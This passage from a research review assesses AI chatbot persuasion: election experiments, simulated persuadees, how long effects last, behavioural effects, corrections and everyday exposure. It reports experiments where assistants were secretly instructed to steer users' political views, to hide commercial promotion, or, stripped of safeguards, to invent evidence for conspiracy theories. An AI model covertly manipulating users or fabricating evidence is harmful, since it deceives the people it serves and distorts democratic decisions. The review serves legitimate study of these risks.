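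Hölbling and colleagues tested whether AI model, format and topic explained the differences between studies. None had a clear effect on its own. When they put all three into one statistical model, AI's persuasiveness relative to humans was 0.49 SD lower in single messages than in conversations, and the three factors together accounted for 82% of the variation between studies. They warn that the combined model may be overfitted, meaning that it has too many parameters for the data and has fitted noise. Their list of studies supports the warning. Every comparison with GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 used a single message, and every one with Claude used a conversation. GPT-4 appeared in both formats, but its conversations were about politics and its single messages were about health. The data can therefore separate the effect of format from that of topic only if topic is assumed to matter equally for every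 AI model. The combined model also ranks GPT-3 above GPT-4, which is hard to believe.

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither interactive messages nor messages tailored to the recipient were clearly more persuasive than a generic message. Where conversation does help, it may be mainly because a long exchange lets the AI provide more information, though none of these studies tests that directly.

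Hackenburg and colleagues' estimates are the better guide to what a current model can do in a long text conversation. The meta-analysis is more useful for leaflets, short posts and other settings where the AI sends only one brief message, though the models it covers are now old.

### Voters and political advertising

Elections are a harder test because many voters already have firm opinions about the candidates. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in *Nature* in December 2025, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans talk to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, about two months before the 2024 presidential election. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary by Vargiu and Nai (2025) in the same journal, describes the method and results. Participants exchanged three rounds of messages with the AI, which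 had instructions to stay polite and factual and to adapt its arguments to the person's political preferences. Support for the candidate it favoured rose by around 2–3 points on a 0–100 scale. The chatbots were more persuasive when they discussed policy rather than personality, and they moved opponents more than existing supporters.

The researchers repeated the experiment before the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland, where Brewminate, citing *Nature*'s news reporter, gives an average shift of about ten points. They also ran it on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, for which Vargiu and Nai report a double-digit effect. Familiarity could plausibly explain the gap. By the autumn of 2024, Americans had heard about Trump for years, but probably few had spent much time on the details of psychedelics law. However, the experiments also differed in other ways,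 and they did not isolate the effect of familiarity.

Nature Asia (2025) adds that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. Knowing this may have reduced all of the effects, given what Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found when they disclosed a chatbot's instructions.

These results are best known for a comparison with television. According to 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections*, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, about four times the effect of video advertisements from the 2016 and 2020 campaigns. That implies an advertisement moved voters about 1 point. But the 3.9 points describe only likely Trump voters. Vargiu and Nai give 2–3 points for the American experiment as a whole, which makes the ratio closer to two or three.

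Vargiu and Nai also cite a realistic estimate that political advertising changes vote choices by less than one percentage point. This figure is not directly comparable to the chatbot's 2–3 points, because it is a share of voters and the chatbot's figure is movement on a rating scale. One conversation is also not equivalent to one advertisement in practice, because a campaign can show the same person dozens of advertisements without permission, while a conversation needs several minutes of the voter's cooperation.

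### Choosing a yardstick

Researchers can express how persuasive an AI is in several ways, each suited to a different question. In the table below, the advertising comparison comes from Lin and colleagues' American experiment, and the other figures come from Hackenburg and colleagues.

| Yardstick | Result | What could change it without any change in the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute effect | About 13 points on a 0–100 scale | Issues, starting opinions, participants |
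| Ratio to a human persuader | About 2.7 times a random layperson, 1.6 times an elite debater | The humans' skill and what the chat interface lets them do |
| Ratio to an advertisement | About 4 times, among likely Trump voters | The advertisement, and whether the figure covers opponents or everyone |
| Opponents converted | 48% with AI, 24–34% with human persuaders | How close opponents were to the midpoint |

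The absolute effect is the right one to multiply by persistence and exposure, because it is measured against no persuasion at all. The ratio to a human is more useful for deciding whether a campaign would replace its staff with chatbots. Even if the AI's effect were known exactly, that ratio could be anywhere from about 2.1 to 3.9, because the interval for random laypeople's effect runs from 3.3 to 6.1 points. The ratio can also double simply because the human comparison group is weaker, and it doesn't show how many opinions changed.

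Conversion is the easiest measure to understand and perhaps the easiest to misread. It counts people who began on the opposing side and finished in support, so it includes a move from 49 to 51 but not one from 5 to 45. The 48% figure also includes people who would have crossed the midpoint after a neutral conversation, because some people answer a little differently the second time. The difference between AI and human persuaders is more reliable, since this random variation affects both groups. AI converted 16.5 percentage points more of its opponents than humans did.

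None of these measures is enough to forecast whether a society can still change course, but conversion comes closest to how a vote usually works. Results would be more informative if researchers published the full distribution of ratings from before and after the conversation, so that others could apply whatever threshold a particular decision requires.

### Can AI stand in for the participants?

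Experiments with people are slow and expensive, and some would be unethical, such as testing how well a model can defraud someone. Researchers have therefore tried using AI in place of the human audience. These substitutes are useful for forecasting only if they predict how real people respond.

The simplest substitute is an AI judge, a model that reads an argument and estimates whether it would persuade people. In *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, Singh, Singla and colleagues (2025) found that models at the time were barely better than chance at predicting which version of a company's message would do better on social media. They measured engagement, such as likes, which is very different from a change of opinion.

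Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, used a more direct measure from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, where people post an opinion and publicly acknowledge any reply that changes their mind. The researchers collected 3,016 pairs of replies to the same post, one successful and one not, and asked eight models to judge each reply separately while playing the part of the original poster. The models were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.079 to 0.178. GPT-5.5 did best. People responded better than the models to new ideas and confident language, while the models preferred replies that stayed close to the original post. The models also agreed with one another more than with the human posters, so a panel of AI judges could agree unanimously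 on a wrong answer.

*Ψ-Bench* (2026) reports much better results from an AI judge, whose scores closely matched recorded changes of view in online debates. But this judge's task may have been easier, because it scored whole dialogues. If these included the persuadee's later replies, the judge could have used them to recognise persuasion that had already happened, which is easier than predicting whether a message will persuade someone.

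A simulated persuadee is a model that plays a person and reports that person's opinion as it changes. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) simulated 391 British participants, who had read Reddit comments about basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs. When the researchers supplied each person's real starting opinion, five of six models showed no clear bias in the average final opinion. When the models had to infer the starting opinion from the person's demographic details and personality, all six failed on this measure.

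Even with the right starting point, the models changed their simulated opinions more often than people did, but by less. Their rankings of which comments were convincing had almost no correlation with the participants' rankings (between −0.04 and 0.02), perhaps partly because the participants disagreed with one another. A simulator can get the average opinion roughly right and still be useless for choosing the more persuasive of two messages.

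Moore and colleagues asked people to rate their belief after every message, a method called belief tracing. About half barely moved, while the rest shifted considerably early on and then drifted partway back. The researchers caution that this split mostly reflects how far people moved overall, so it may not indicate two distinct types of person. They then tested ordinary AI models as simulated persuadees against a deliberately useless persuader that only repeated "This proposition is true" or "This proposition is false". The simulated persuadees moved more in response to this persuader than to GPT-5's arguments. In one conversation about internet censorship, a simulated persuadee's rating jumped from 3 to 92 out of 100.

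The team built an alternative simulator that stores its beliefs in a Bayesian network, which links related beliefs and gives each a probability. For the claim that social media make people stupid, one linked belief might be that short videos reduce attention spans. A language model splits each message into separate arguments, the network updates the probabilities of the beliefs they affect, and the language model writes a reply that reflects the new probabilities. This simulator was hard to sway by repetition. It ranked the useless persuader last of six, whereas one of the two ordinary simulators ranked it first and the other second, ahead of most of the leading commercial models.

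The network predicted real people only slightly better than the two ordinary simulators did. Moore and colleagues compared simulated outcomes with those of 76 real people who had started with similar beliefs, using a single statement. The network's average error was 0.143 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.145 for both ordinary simulators. The network scored far higher for resembling a human, 81 out of 100 compared with about 65, but another AI model assigned those scores.

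The automated tests rank models differently, which suggests that they don't all measure the same ability. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) ran nine published tests on the same fifteen models. Seven models came first on at least one test, and Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another. Eight of the tests gave consistent results when repeated on different items, and the average rank correlation between those eight was 0.25, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Tests of honest argument produced moderately similar rankings, which mostly tracked the models' general ability. The rankings from tests of manipulation were not similar to those or to one another.

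Some of the disagreement came from models refusing to take part. Dementaviciute and colleagues scored a refusal as zero persuasion, and refusals reduced the agreement between tests by about a quarter. A capable model that declines to play a con artist can therefore score lower than a weak one that tries. The low score is accurate for the model as released, but misleading about what somebody could do with it after removing the safeguards. A forecaster needs both a score that counts refusals as failures and one that excludes them.

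For now, automated tests are best used to decide which models and instructions to test on people. A developer could score hundreds of variants with a simulator, test a few dozen of them on human participants, and compare the two rankings. The human tests would need to include some variants that the simulator ranked low, to reveal any persuasive ones it had missed.

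## Measuring whether the effect lasts and changes behaviour

Most persuasion experiments record opinions within minutes of the conversation, which is too soon to show whether the change lasts. Suppose a chatbot persuades a resident of the invented city to support the charge for driving into the centre, and the city votes on it six months later. She may have drifted back to her old view by then, so a forecaster needs to know how much of the effect persists. She may also still support the charge but not vote, so researchers have to measure what people do as well as what they think. If she supports it because of something false the chatbot told her, it matters whether a correction would change her mind back, because a society whose members still respond to corrections can still reverse a bad decision.

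### How quickly the effect fades

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues sent a follow-up survey to everyone their AI and human persuaders had tried to persuade. In the three studies of political attitudes, 2,782 people, a little over two-thirds of the original group, rated the same policies again 5 to 10 months after their conversations. AI's effect fell from 12.9 points on the 0–100 scale to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9), which is indistinguishable from zero. AI's lead over the human persuaders shrank from more than 5 points to 1.5.

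AI therefore kept about 14% of its effect and the humans about 5%, but both shares are very uncertain. Dividing the ends of AI's interval by 12.9 gives a range of 3% to 26%, and the humans' true share could be just as high. The follow-up shows no sign that AI's effect faded faster than the humans', although there was some reason to expect it to. AI's long, rapid messages leave people little time to think of counterarguments, and opinions that people adopt without much thought tend not to last.

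Earlier follow-ups covered shorter periods. In the best known, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), Americans who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo for about eight minutes. Their belief fell by 16.8 points more than that of a control group that chatted about something else. Ten days and two months later, it had not changed significantly from its level just after the conversation.

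Effects on opinions about policies and candidates have faded faster. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36% to 42% of the effect remained after one month, and Vargiu and Nai report that about a third of the effect on American voters lasted that long. Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that presented it favourably. The effect fell from 0.168 SD to 0.101 SD in three weeks, a loss of 40%. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), Democrats felt warmer towards Republicans after a five-minute chat about how Republicans think about environmental policy, but most of the increase had disappeared a week later.

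By contrast, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that shifts in moral judgement were at least as large after two weeks as immediately after the chat. That comparison is based on about 45 people and is only just statistically significant.

Conspiracy beliefs may have stayed down because they concern facts. Someone who learns that a piece of evidence was forged has no particular reason to believe it again. An opinion about a tax or a candidate also depends on values, party loyalty and the news, which keep influencing people after the conversation. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but a forecaster should at least use a persistence figure for the same kind of opinion over a similar length of time. Applying the two-month result for conspiracy theories to policy opinions after ten months would overstate the remaining effect about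 sevenfold.

### Dropout and repeated questions

A follow-up survey measures only the participants who come back, and often most don't. For the *Talk2AI* dataset (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026), 2,644 Italians registered for four weekly conversations with a chatbot, 814 finished all four, and 770 passed the quality checks.

Dropout can make an effect appear when there is none. Suppose the city's chatbot no longer has any effect after six months. Half of the people who talked to it rate the charge at 55 and the other half at 39, so their average is 47, the same as the control group's. If 80% of the first half answer the follow-up but only 60% of the second half do, the average among those who answer is 48.1, and the researchers would report an effect of about 1 point. Comparing return rates would not reveal the problem if 70% of the control group also answered, because 70% of the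 treated group did too.

Hackenburg and colleagues found similar return rates for people who had talked to AI and to humans, which on its own would not rule out this error. They also reweighted the data and calculated how far uneven dropout could have distorted the comparison, and AI's lead over humans remained after both checks. Costello, Pennycook and Rand assumed that the 14% of participants who missed the follow-up had fully returned to their original belief, which still left an effect of 12.7 points. This assumption is cautious but not the worst case, since some of the missing people could have become firmer believers than before.

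*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested conversations with a language model on people who held conspiracy theories about the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump or the September 2025 killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. The conversations, held within days of each event, lowered belief by about 7 points. The researchers later asked the same people about new events to see whether their scepticism carried over. Two months after the Trump conversations, participants had about half the odds of the control groups of thinking that the truth about a second attempt on his life would stay hidden. About a month after the Kirk conversations, there was no detectable effect on conspiracy beliefs about a shooting at a Michigan church (−0.5 points, interval −3.3 to 2.4).

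The Kirk study found some evidence that whether people returned depended on which conversation they had and what they believed after it, much as in the city example. To guard against this in the Trump study, the researchers weighted each returning participant by one divided by their estimated chance of returning, so that someone with a 50% chance counted as two people. The result held after this weighting. However, weighting can correct only for differences that researchers have measured, and people may drop out for other reasons.

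Asking the same question twice causes a different error. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) tested whether help from a chatbot made people in three countries better at telling true claims from false ones. Americans appeared to retain some improvement a week later, but their earlier exposure to the claims fully explained it. A control group that answers the same questions removes most of this error. However, a control group does not help if persuaded people remember the answer they gave straight after the conversation and repeat it to seem consistent. Researchers could check for that by asking some participants only at the follow-up.

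### Does repetition build up the effect?

People can talk to a chatbot many times, so even a short-lived effect might accumulate. Suppose each conversation adds e points, and a fraction r of the existing effect survives until the next one. The effect is e just after the first conversation, e + re after the second, and e + re + r²e after the third. The total approaches

e/(1 − r).

If each monthly conversation adds e = 10 points and a fraction r = 0.4 of the effect remains a month later, the effect measured after each conversation rises from 10 to 14, 15.6 and 16.2 points, then levels off at about 16.7. At that level, it falls to about 6.7 points just before each new conversation. If the conversations stop and the effect keeps fading at the same rate, almost nothing is left after ten months.

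The formula assumes that effects add up, so the twelfth conversation moves a person as far as the first, which cannot be right when conversations are frequent. If 40% of an effect survives four weeks of steady fading, about 80% survives one week. Weekly conversations would then push the total effect to 49 points, raising the city's average rating of the charge from 47 to 96.

The effect probably doesn't fade at a steady rate either. If each month left 40% of the previous month's effect, about 0.01% would remain after ten months, but Hackenburg and colleagues found roughly 14% remaining at a median of ten months. Opinion seems to slip back quickly at first and then much more slowly. If that last 14% never faded, a conversation that shifted someone's opinion by 10 points would leave a permanent shift of 1.4 points. The table compares three sets of assumptions for someone who has twelve monthly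 conversations. All three assume that 40% of a conversation's effect remains after the first month.

| Assumption | Effect just after the twelfth conversation | Effect ten months later |
|---|---|---|
| A new conversation restores the effect to 10 points but adds nothing beyond that | 10 points | About 0 |
| Effects add up and keep fading at the same rate | 16.7 points | About 0 |
| Effects add up, and 14% of each one never fades | 29 points | 17 points |

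The small part of the effect that remains after a year matters more for a forecast of lasting change than the larger part that remains after a month. It is also much harder to measure, because distinguishing a 1-point effect from zero requires a long study and a large sample.

The few relevant tests support the first row of the table more than the other rows. *One Dose Is Not Enough*, an experiment with World Health Organization graphics that corrected false claims about Covid-19, found that a second correction preserved the benefit of the first but did not add to it. In the eight-week covert experiment by Velez and colleagues, the effect did not grow over time, and people whose habits exposed them to more than twice as many persuasive conversations were no more persuaded. But even those people averaged fewer than two such conversations, and basic income came up only in passing.

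Familiarity could instead make each conversation more effective than the last. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people became slightly more willing to take a chatbot's advice over successive sessions. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) found that participants' agreement with the AI rose from 23.0% to 28.5% over a month. However, people who agree more readily during a conversation may not hold a changed opinion afterwards. Carrillo and colleagues followed people through four conversations on one topic but describe no comparison group that went without them, so their data cannot separate persuasion that builds up over time from the effect of answering the same questions every week.

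Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations as a question for future research. A good test would randomly assign people to one, four or twelve open conversations about the same policy and survey them all a year later. Until someone runs this test, a forecaster should calculate the forecast with each of the table's three rows and see how much the result changes.

### From opinions to actions

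Hackenburg and colleagues' fourth study measured donations. It compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had spent seven years raising money for Save the Children. After a typed conversation, each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence (interval 16.6 to 26.0) and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence (1.5 to 11.6). More people gave something after talking to the AI, and those who gave donated larger amounts.

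The researchers describe the AI as more than three times as effective as the canvassers, but the wide interval for the canvassers makes that ratio very uncertain. The stakes were also low. Giving away part of an unexpected pound is much easier than donating about £36, the average AppcoUK had raised per donor in its real campaigns.

About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1 and the same choice, and could no longer detect an effect of either the AI or the canvassers. But the charity still had the money from the first round. Votes can also have consequences that outlast the opinions behind them. If the city holds its referendum the day after the conversations, a majority that would have disappeared a few months later is enough to bring in the charge. Forecasting a single decision therefore requires measuring the size of the effect on the day people decide.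 Measuring how long the effect lasts is necessary for forecasting how people will judge later decisions.

Changes in opinion are a poor guide to changes in behaviour. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), British participants had a short conversation with a chatbot and could then sign a real petition with their name and email address. The chatbot raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, where it moved support for the petition by only 0.15 standard deviations on an opinion scale.

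The researchers also compared persuasion strategies. Telling the chatbot to provide information about the issue worked best for changing opinions but worst for getting signatures. It raised the signing rate by 16.2 percentage points, compared with 23.7 for a chatbot that could combine all the strategies. Opinions changed mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who did. A campaign can therefore get people to act without changing many opinions.

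Across the 15 experimental conditions in the first experiment, the effects on opinion and on signing were almost uncorrelated (0.05). Across the eight strategies in the second, the correlation was 0.18. The two effects could still be related. With only eight strategies, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, so the second experiment could have missed a fairly strong relationship. The reversed ranking of the information strategy is more revealing, because Hackenburg and colleagues used a similar instruction in all their studies of political attitudes. The AI that is best at changing opinions may not be the best at getting people to act.

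Some behaviour is much easier to change than political opinion. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) asked 2,012 frequent readers of e-books to choose one from a real catalogue. The researchers had secretly picked a fifth of the titles at random to be "sponsored". People using a search engine that ranked these titles near the top chose one 22.4% of the time, barely more than chance. The figure was 26.8% with a chatbot that listed them first but described them neutrally, and 61.2% with a chatbot told to promote them. Warning people and labelling the sponsored books lowered this only to 55.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. When the chatbot was told to hide that it was promoting the books, the figure dropped to 40.7%, but people also became worse at noticing which books it was promoting.

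Participants could then swap their book for $1. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no clear difference between the groups, so the promoted books seem to have appealed to people about as much as freely chosen ones. That also helps explain the large effect, since most readers probably had no strong preference among unfamiliar titles for the chatbot to overcome. A forecaster could not assume a similar 39-point gain over search in an election, where many voters have made up their minds.

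Beliefs can also change without a visible change in behaviour. In *Measuring the effects of misinformation exposure and beliefs on behavioural intentions*, people who saw false anti-vaccine headlines several times rated them as more accurate than people who saw them once did, but their intentions to get vaccinated were no different. Changes in opinion don't convert into votes, signatures or money at a fixed rate, so a forecast about behaviour needs evidence about that behaviour or something close to it.

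### Can a correction undo it?

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) measured belief before persuasion, after it, and again after a correction. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a chatbot argued for or against it. The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with nearly all its safeguards removed and permission to invent evidence. Belief rose by 13.6 points on a 0–100 scale when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. Ordinary GPT-4o was about as persuasive as this version in both directions.

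Everyone who had heard the case for a conspiracy theory then received a correction. They read a notice that the AI might have used false information and confirmed that they understood it. A second chatbot, which had the full transcript and the first chatbot's instructions, then rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below its level before the persuasive conversation. With the ordinary GPT-4o, it fell by 15.4 points and ended 3.2 points below that initial level.

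People were also less willing to spread the false beliefs than the chatbot's success in persuading them might suggest. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a social media post before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it. After a chatbot argued against their theory, the proportion willing to publish a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points. When the chatbot argued for the theory, that proportion rose by no more than 9 points with any of the four models, although three of them increased belief by 16 to 23 points. The fourth, GPT-5.2, mostly refused to promote conspiracy theories or argued against them, and belief fell by 14 points.

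These results weigh against the idea that a single conversation leaves people with opinions they cannot give up. Most of the effect on political attitudes fades on its own, and a direct rebuttal can remove a false belief within minutes. Irreversible change would have to happen some other way. The faction in the AI safety law example could keep party members opposed to the law by talking to them every month, even if each conversation's effect soon wore off. Or a temporary majority could pass a law that is very hard to repeal.

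The corrections also had advantages that most real ones lack. They came immediately, participants could not skip them, and the second chatbot knew exactly which claims to rebut. The notice made it fairly obvious which answer the researchers considered correct, so some of the drop may reflect a wish to give that answer. Participants had started out unsure about the theory and had believed the chatbot for only a few minutes. They had not joined a group, lost friends or made a public commitment because of the new belief.

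Disclosure without a rebuttal did much less in Salvi and colleagues' experiment. When the researchers told participants which books the chatbot had been promoting, the share who kept their book instead of the dollar fell by only about 5 percentage points. Keeping a promoted book is not necessarily a mistake, since the reader may enjoy it. But regulators may be disappointed if they expect people to reverse a decision as soon as they learn that someone steered them towards it.

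Costello, Pelrine and colleagues did not survey participants again, so they could not tell whether the correction lasted longer than the persuasion. If 30% of the original 13.6-point rise remained after six months but only 10% of the 19.2-point correction did, belief would be about 2 points higher than at the start. New persuasion could also undo a correction. In *One Dose Is Not Enough*, the benefit of the health graphics was short-lived when people saw the misinformation again soon afterwards.

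A bigger gap in the evidence concerns people who avoid corrections. If only 30% of those persuaded of a conspiracy theory ever saw a rebuttal, and it worked as well on them as in the experiment, average belief would still be about 7.8 points above its starting level (13.6 − 0.3 × 19.2), before any natural fading. The true figure could be higher, because the people who refuse a correction may be the ones the chatbot persuaded most. Researchers could find out by offering corrections instead of requiring them, delaying some by several months, and then surveying everyone, including the people who declined.

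## Estimating how much persuasion happens in everyday use

Survey experiments pay people to talk with a chatbot that tries to persuade them, but in ordinary life most people may never have such a conversation. A forecaster therefore has to multiply the effect of a conversation by the chance that it happens. Doubling that chance would change average opinion as much as doubling the chatbot's persuasiveness. Yet most research on AI persuasion looks at attitude change under "enforced exposure", as Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) point out in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*.

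### The eight-week field experiment

Velez and colleagues measured exposure and effect together in the summer of 2026. They built an assistant with the usual features of ChatGPT or Claude, such as web search, file upload and voice, and emailed invitations to 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, of whom 4,423 enrolled. People who already used AI could bring a summary of their preferences written by their usual assistant. For about four weeks, participants used the new assistant for paid tasks, such as planning trips and checking political claims. Their average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

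The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 participants into three groups. For eight weeks, 1,106 people used the ordinary assistant, while 1,422 used one with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income. The remaining 632 also used the ordinary assistant, but during the final survey they had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view. The researchers told the secretly instructed assistant to wait for an opening, such as a question about jobs, taxes or automation, and then add one or two sentences of argument, at most once per conversation. Everyone earned $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations.

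The covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 SD (95% interval from almost exactly zero to 0.069), while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36 SD (0.31 to 0.41). Even the top of the covert interval is about a fifth of the open effect. On the yes-or-no question, the covert effect was 1 percentage point, which could easily be due to chance, and the open effect was 21 points.

The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the covert group to hear about basic income, but after five weeks only a third had. In all three groups, they then added an economics story to the daily news digest and put suggested topics about money and the economy on the home page. By the end, 60% of the covert group had encountered at least one mention. At the earlier pace, reaching that share would have taken another 11 weeks.

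The assistant brought up basic income in about 3.4% of all the covert group's conversations, although the researchers had chosen the topic because so many conversations offer a chance to raise it. Economic problems made up 1.8% of conversations on the platform, and everyday questions about money and work another 4.5%. The war in Iran accounted for 0.7%, immigration for 0.3% and abortion for 0.04%.

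### Few openings and weak arguments

The data don't support attributing the small effect entirely to the lack of openings. Some mentions of basic income were neutral or hedged, but being in the covert group still raised the chance of having at least one conversation in which the assistant argued its assigned side by 51 percentage points. If those conversations had been as persuasive as the open one, the average effect would have been 0.51 × 0.36, or about 0.18 SD, which is five times the actual effect.

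Dividing the covert effect by the share of people who received the argument gives 0.068 SD per person reached (interval 0.000 to 0.136). The open conversation was therefore about five times as persuasive as the covert remarks were among the people who received them. Of the tenfold gap between the open and covert effects, a lack of openings to make the argument accounts for roughly a factor of two, and weaker persuasion accounts for roughly a factor of five. If the assistant had reached everyone in the group without arguing harder, the covert effect would only have doubled.

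The covert effect was probably weaker in part because the covert conversations contained less about basic income, a median of 54 words compared with 212 in the open one. It may also have faded, because the researchers measured the open effect immediately, while a covert remark could be weeks old by the final survey. Among people whose conversations gave the model an opening to raise the topic in the 24 hours before that survey, the effect per person reached was 0.14 SD, about two-fifths of the open effect. This comparison is only suggestive, because what people chose to talk about determined who was in that group. The models were capable of larger effects, since open conversations with the same two models moved opinions on basic income by 0.56 and 0.82 SD in a separate test.

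### What the users noticed

Participants with the covert assistant were 0.13 SD more inclined than the control group to say their assistant was trying to persuade them, and 0.12 SD more inclined to call it biased. They were also 0.11 SD less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Each difference is less than 0.15 points on a five-point scale, but basic income had come up in only about two conversations per person.

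They did not clearly use the assistant less during the eight weeks. They sent 4 fewer messages on average, with an interval from 14.5 fewer to 6.5 more. But the researchers were paying them to keep using it, so we can't tell from this experiment how many unpaid users would have left.

Arguing harder would have made the covert assistant's persuasion more obvious. The open chatbot was about ten times as persuasive as the covert assistant, but it was also about twelve times as noticeable. People rated it 1.55 SD more likely than the neutral chatbot to be trying to persuade them. Velez and colleagues also used the open chatbot's instructions to generate replies to the covert group's opening messages, then scored these and the covert assistant's replies with a model trained to predict which answers users prefer. The covert replies scored 0.41 SD higher. A company that wanted a large effect would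 therefore risk annoying its customers, and outside auditors could catch it by asking the assistant the same questions at regular intervals.

The experiment tested one policy and one assistant over eight weeks. Persuasion should have been easier than usual because basic income is not a prominent issue in American politics, and because payments and suggested topics created extra openings for it. But the instructions were deliberately restrained, the models had no extra training to make them more persuasive, and participants knew they might meet persuasive material. Fewer than one in a thousand invited voters enrolled, and participants were more Democratic and more politically engaged than voters in those states generally. The researchers dropped a follow-up planned for four weeks later because the initial effect was so small, and they have no evidence on how long it lasted.

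### From conversations to people

Companies can count the conversations that touch on a topic, but a forecaster needs to know how many people have them. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic data on American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026. Of those conversations, 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues of any kind, about 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation.

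Half a percent sounds negligible, but somebody who has ten conversations a week has 80 in eight weeks. If each had an independent 0.51% chance of being about an election, the chance of at least one would be

1 − (1 − 0.0051)⁸⁰ ≈ 34%.

Independence is a bad assumption, because people who follow politics bring it up repeatedly and others never do. In the field experiment, participants in the covert group averaged about 65 conversations each. If mentions of basic income had fallen at random on 3.4% of those conversations, 89% of participants would have seen one, but only 60% did. Conversations about elections are probably concentrated among fewer people, since the assistant in the experiment was actively looking for chances to mention basic income. The share of people who discuss an election could therefore be well below a third and still be many times larger than 0.51%.

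People who raise politics with AI are likely to be the most politically engaged, and Velez and colleagues note that their opinions tend to be the hardest to change. A forecaster who combines these people's exposure with an effect measured on people who had never thought about the issue will overestimate how much persuasion happens.

### The exposure calculation

A simple estimate of the average change in a population is

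net shift = (reach × share who have the conversation × effect × persistence) − counter-persuasion − displaced influence.

Reach is the share of the population that the persuader can contact. Counter-persuasion is the shift that the other side achieves by similar means. Displaced influence is the persuasion that would have come from a canvasser, an advertisement or a friend if the AI had not replaced it.

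Suppose the invented city votes on its driving charge a month after the supporters' AI campaign ends. The table compares three ways of reaching residents. The reach figures, the 10% who ask about the vote, and the 8-point effect carried over from the city study are all invented. The 0.26% comes from one campaign's texting results. The rough 50% and the 0.068 SD effect come from the field experiment. That effect is 1.7 points when opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points.

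| | Campaign text messages | Covert remarks by a popular assistant | Open argument by that assistant when users ask about the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 80% | 30% | 30% |
| Share of those reached who have the conversation | 0.26% | 50% | 10% |
| Effect on the 0–100 scale | 8 points | 1.7 points | 8 points |
| Persistence after a month | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Average shift across the city | 0.007 points | 0.10 points | 0.10 points |

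The covert remarks have about a fifth of the effect of a text conversation on each person they reach, but they shift the city's average about fifteen times as far. A weak influence inside a product that people already use can matter more than a strong one they have to opt into. With support starting at 45%, a shift of 0.1 points moves the vote by about 0.16 percentage points, or 800 votes out of 500,000. That could decide an extremely close referendum, but it is too small for an opinion poll to detect.

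Suppose a rival assistant with half as many users covertly argues against the charge, which reduces the shift by 0.05 points. Suppose also that 5% of the first assistant's users would otherwise have talked to a volunteer who favoured the charge and moved them by 5 points. Losing those conversations removes another 0.03 points (0.3 × 0.05 × 5 × 0.4), leaving a net shift of about 0.02 points. Most of the original effect has gone, although many individuals have changed their minds.

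A persistence figure from a follow-up survey already reflects the ordinary news and arguments that participants met in the meantime. Counter-persuasion should therefore include only opposition beyond that, such as a rival's new AI campaign, so that the estimate doesn't subtract the same opposition twice.

The result is also very uncertain. The share of people who have the conversation and the persistence of the effect could each be wrong by a factor of 3, and the size of the effect by a factor of 2. If these errors are independent, they combine to a factor of about 5.5, so the estimate of 0.10 points could easily be 0.02 or 0.55. A good count of how many people have the conversation would narrow that range considerably, while a more precise survey experiment would barely change it.

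### The cost of a persuaded voter

Chen, Kalla and colleagues, who distinguish receiving a message from accepting it, estimated that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people. Simon compares this with $100 for traditional methods and concludes that persuasion is now, in theory, "dirt cheap". Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, adds that the chatbots were about as persuasive as traditional methods, but that traditional methods currently scale better.

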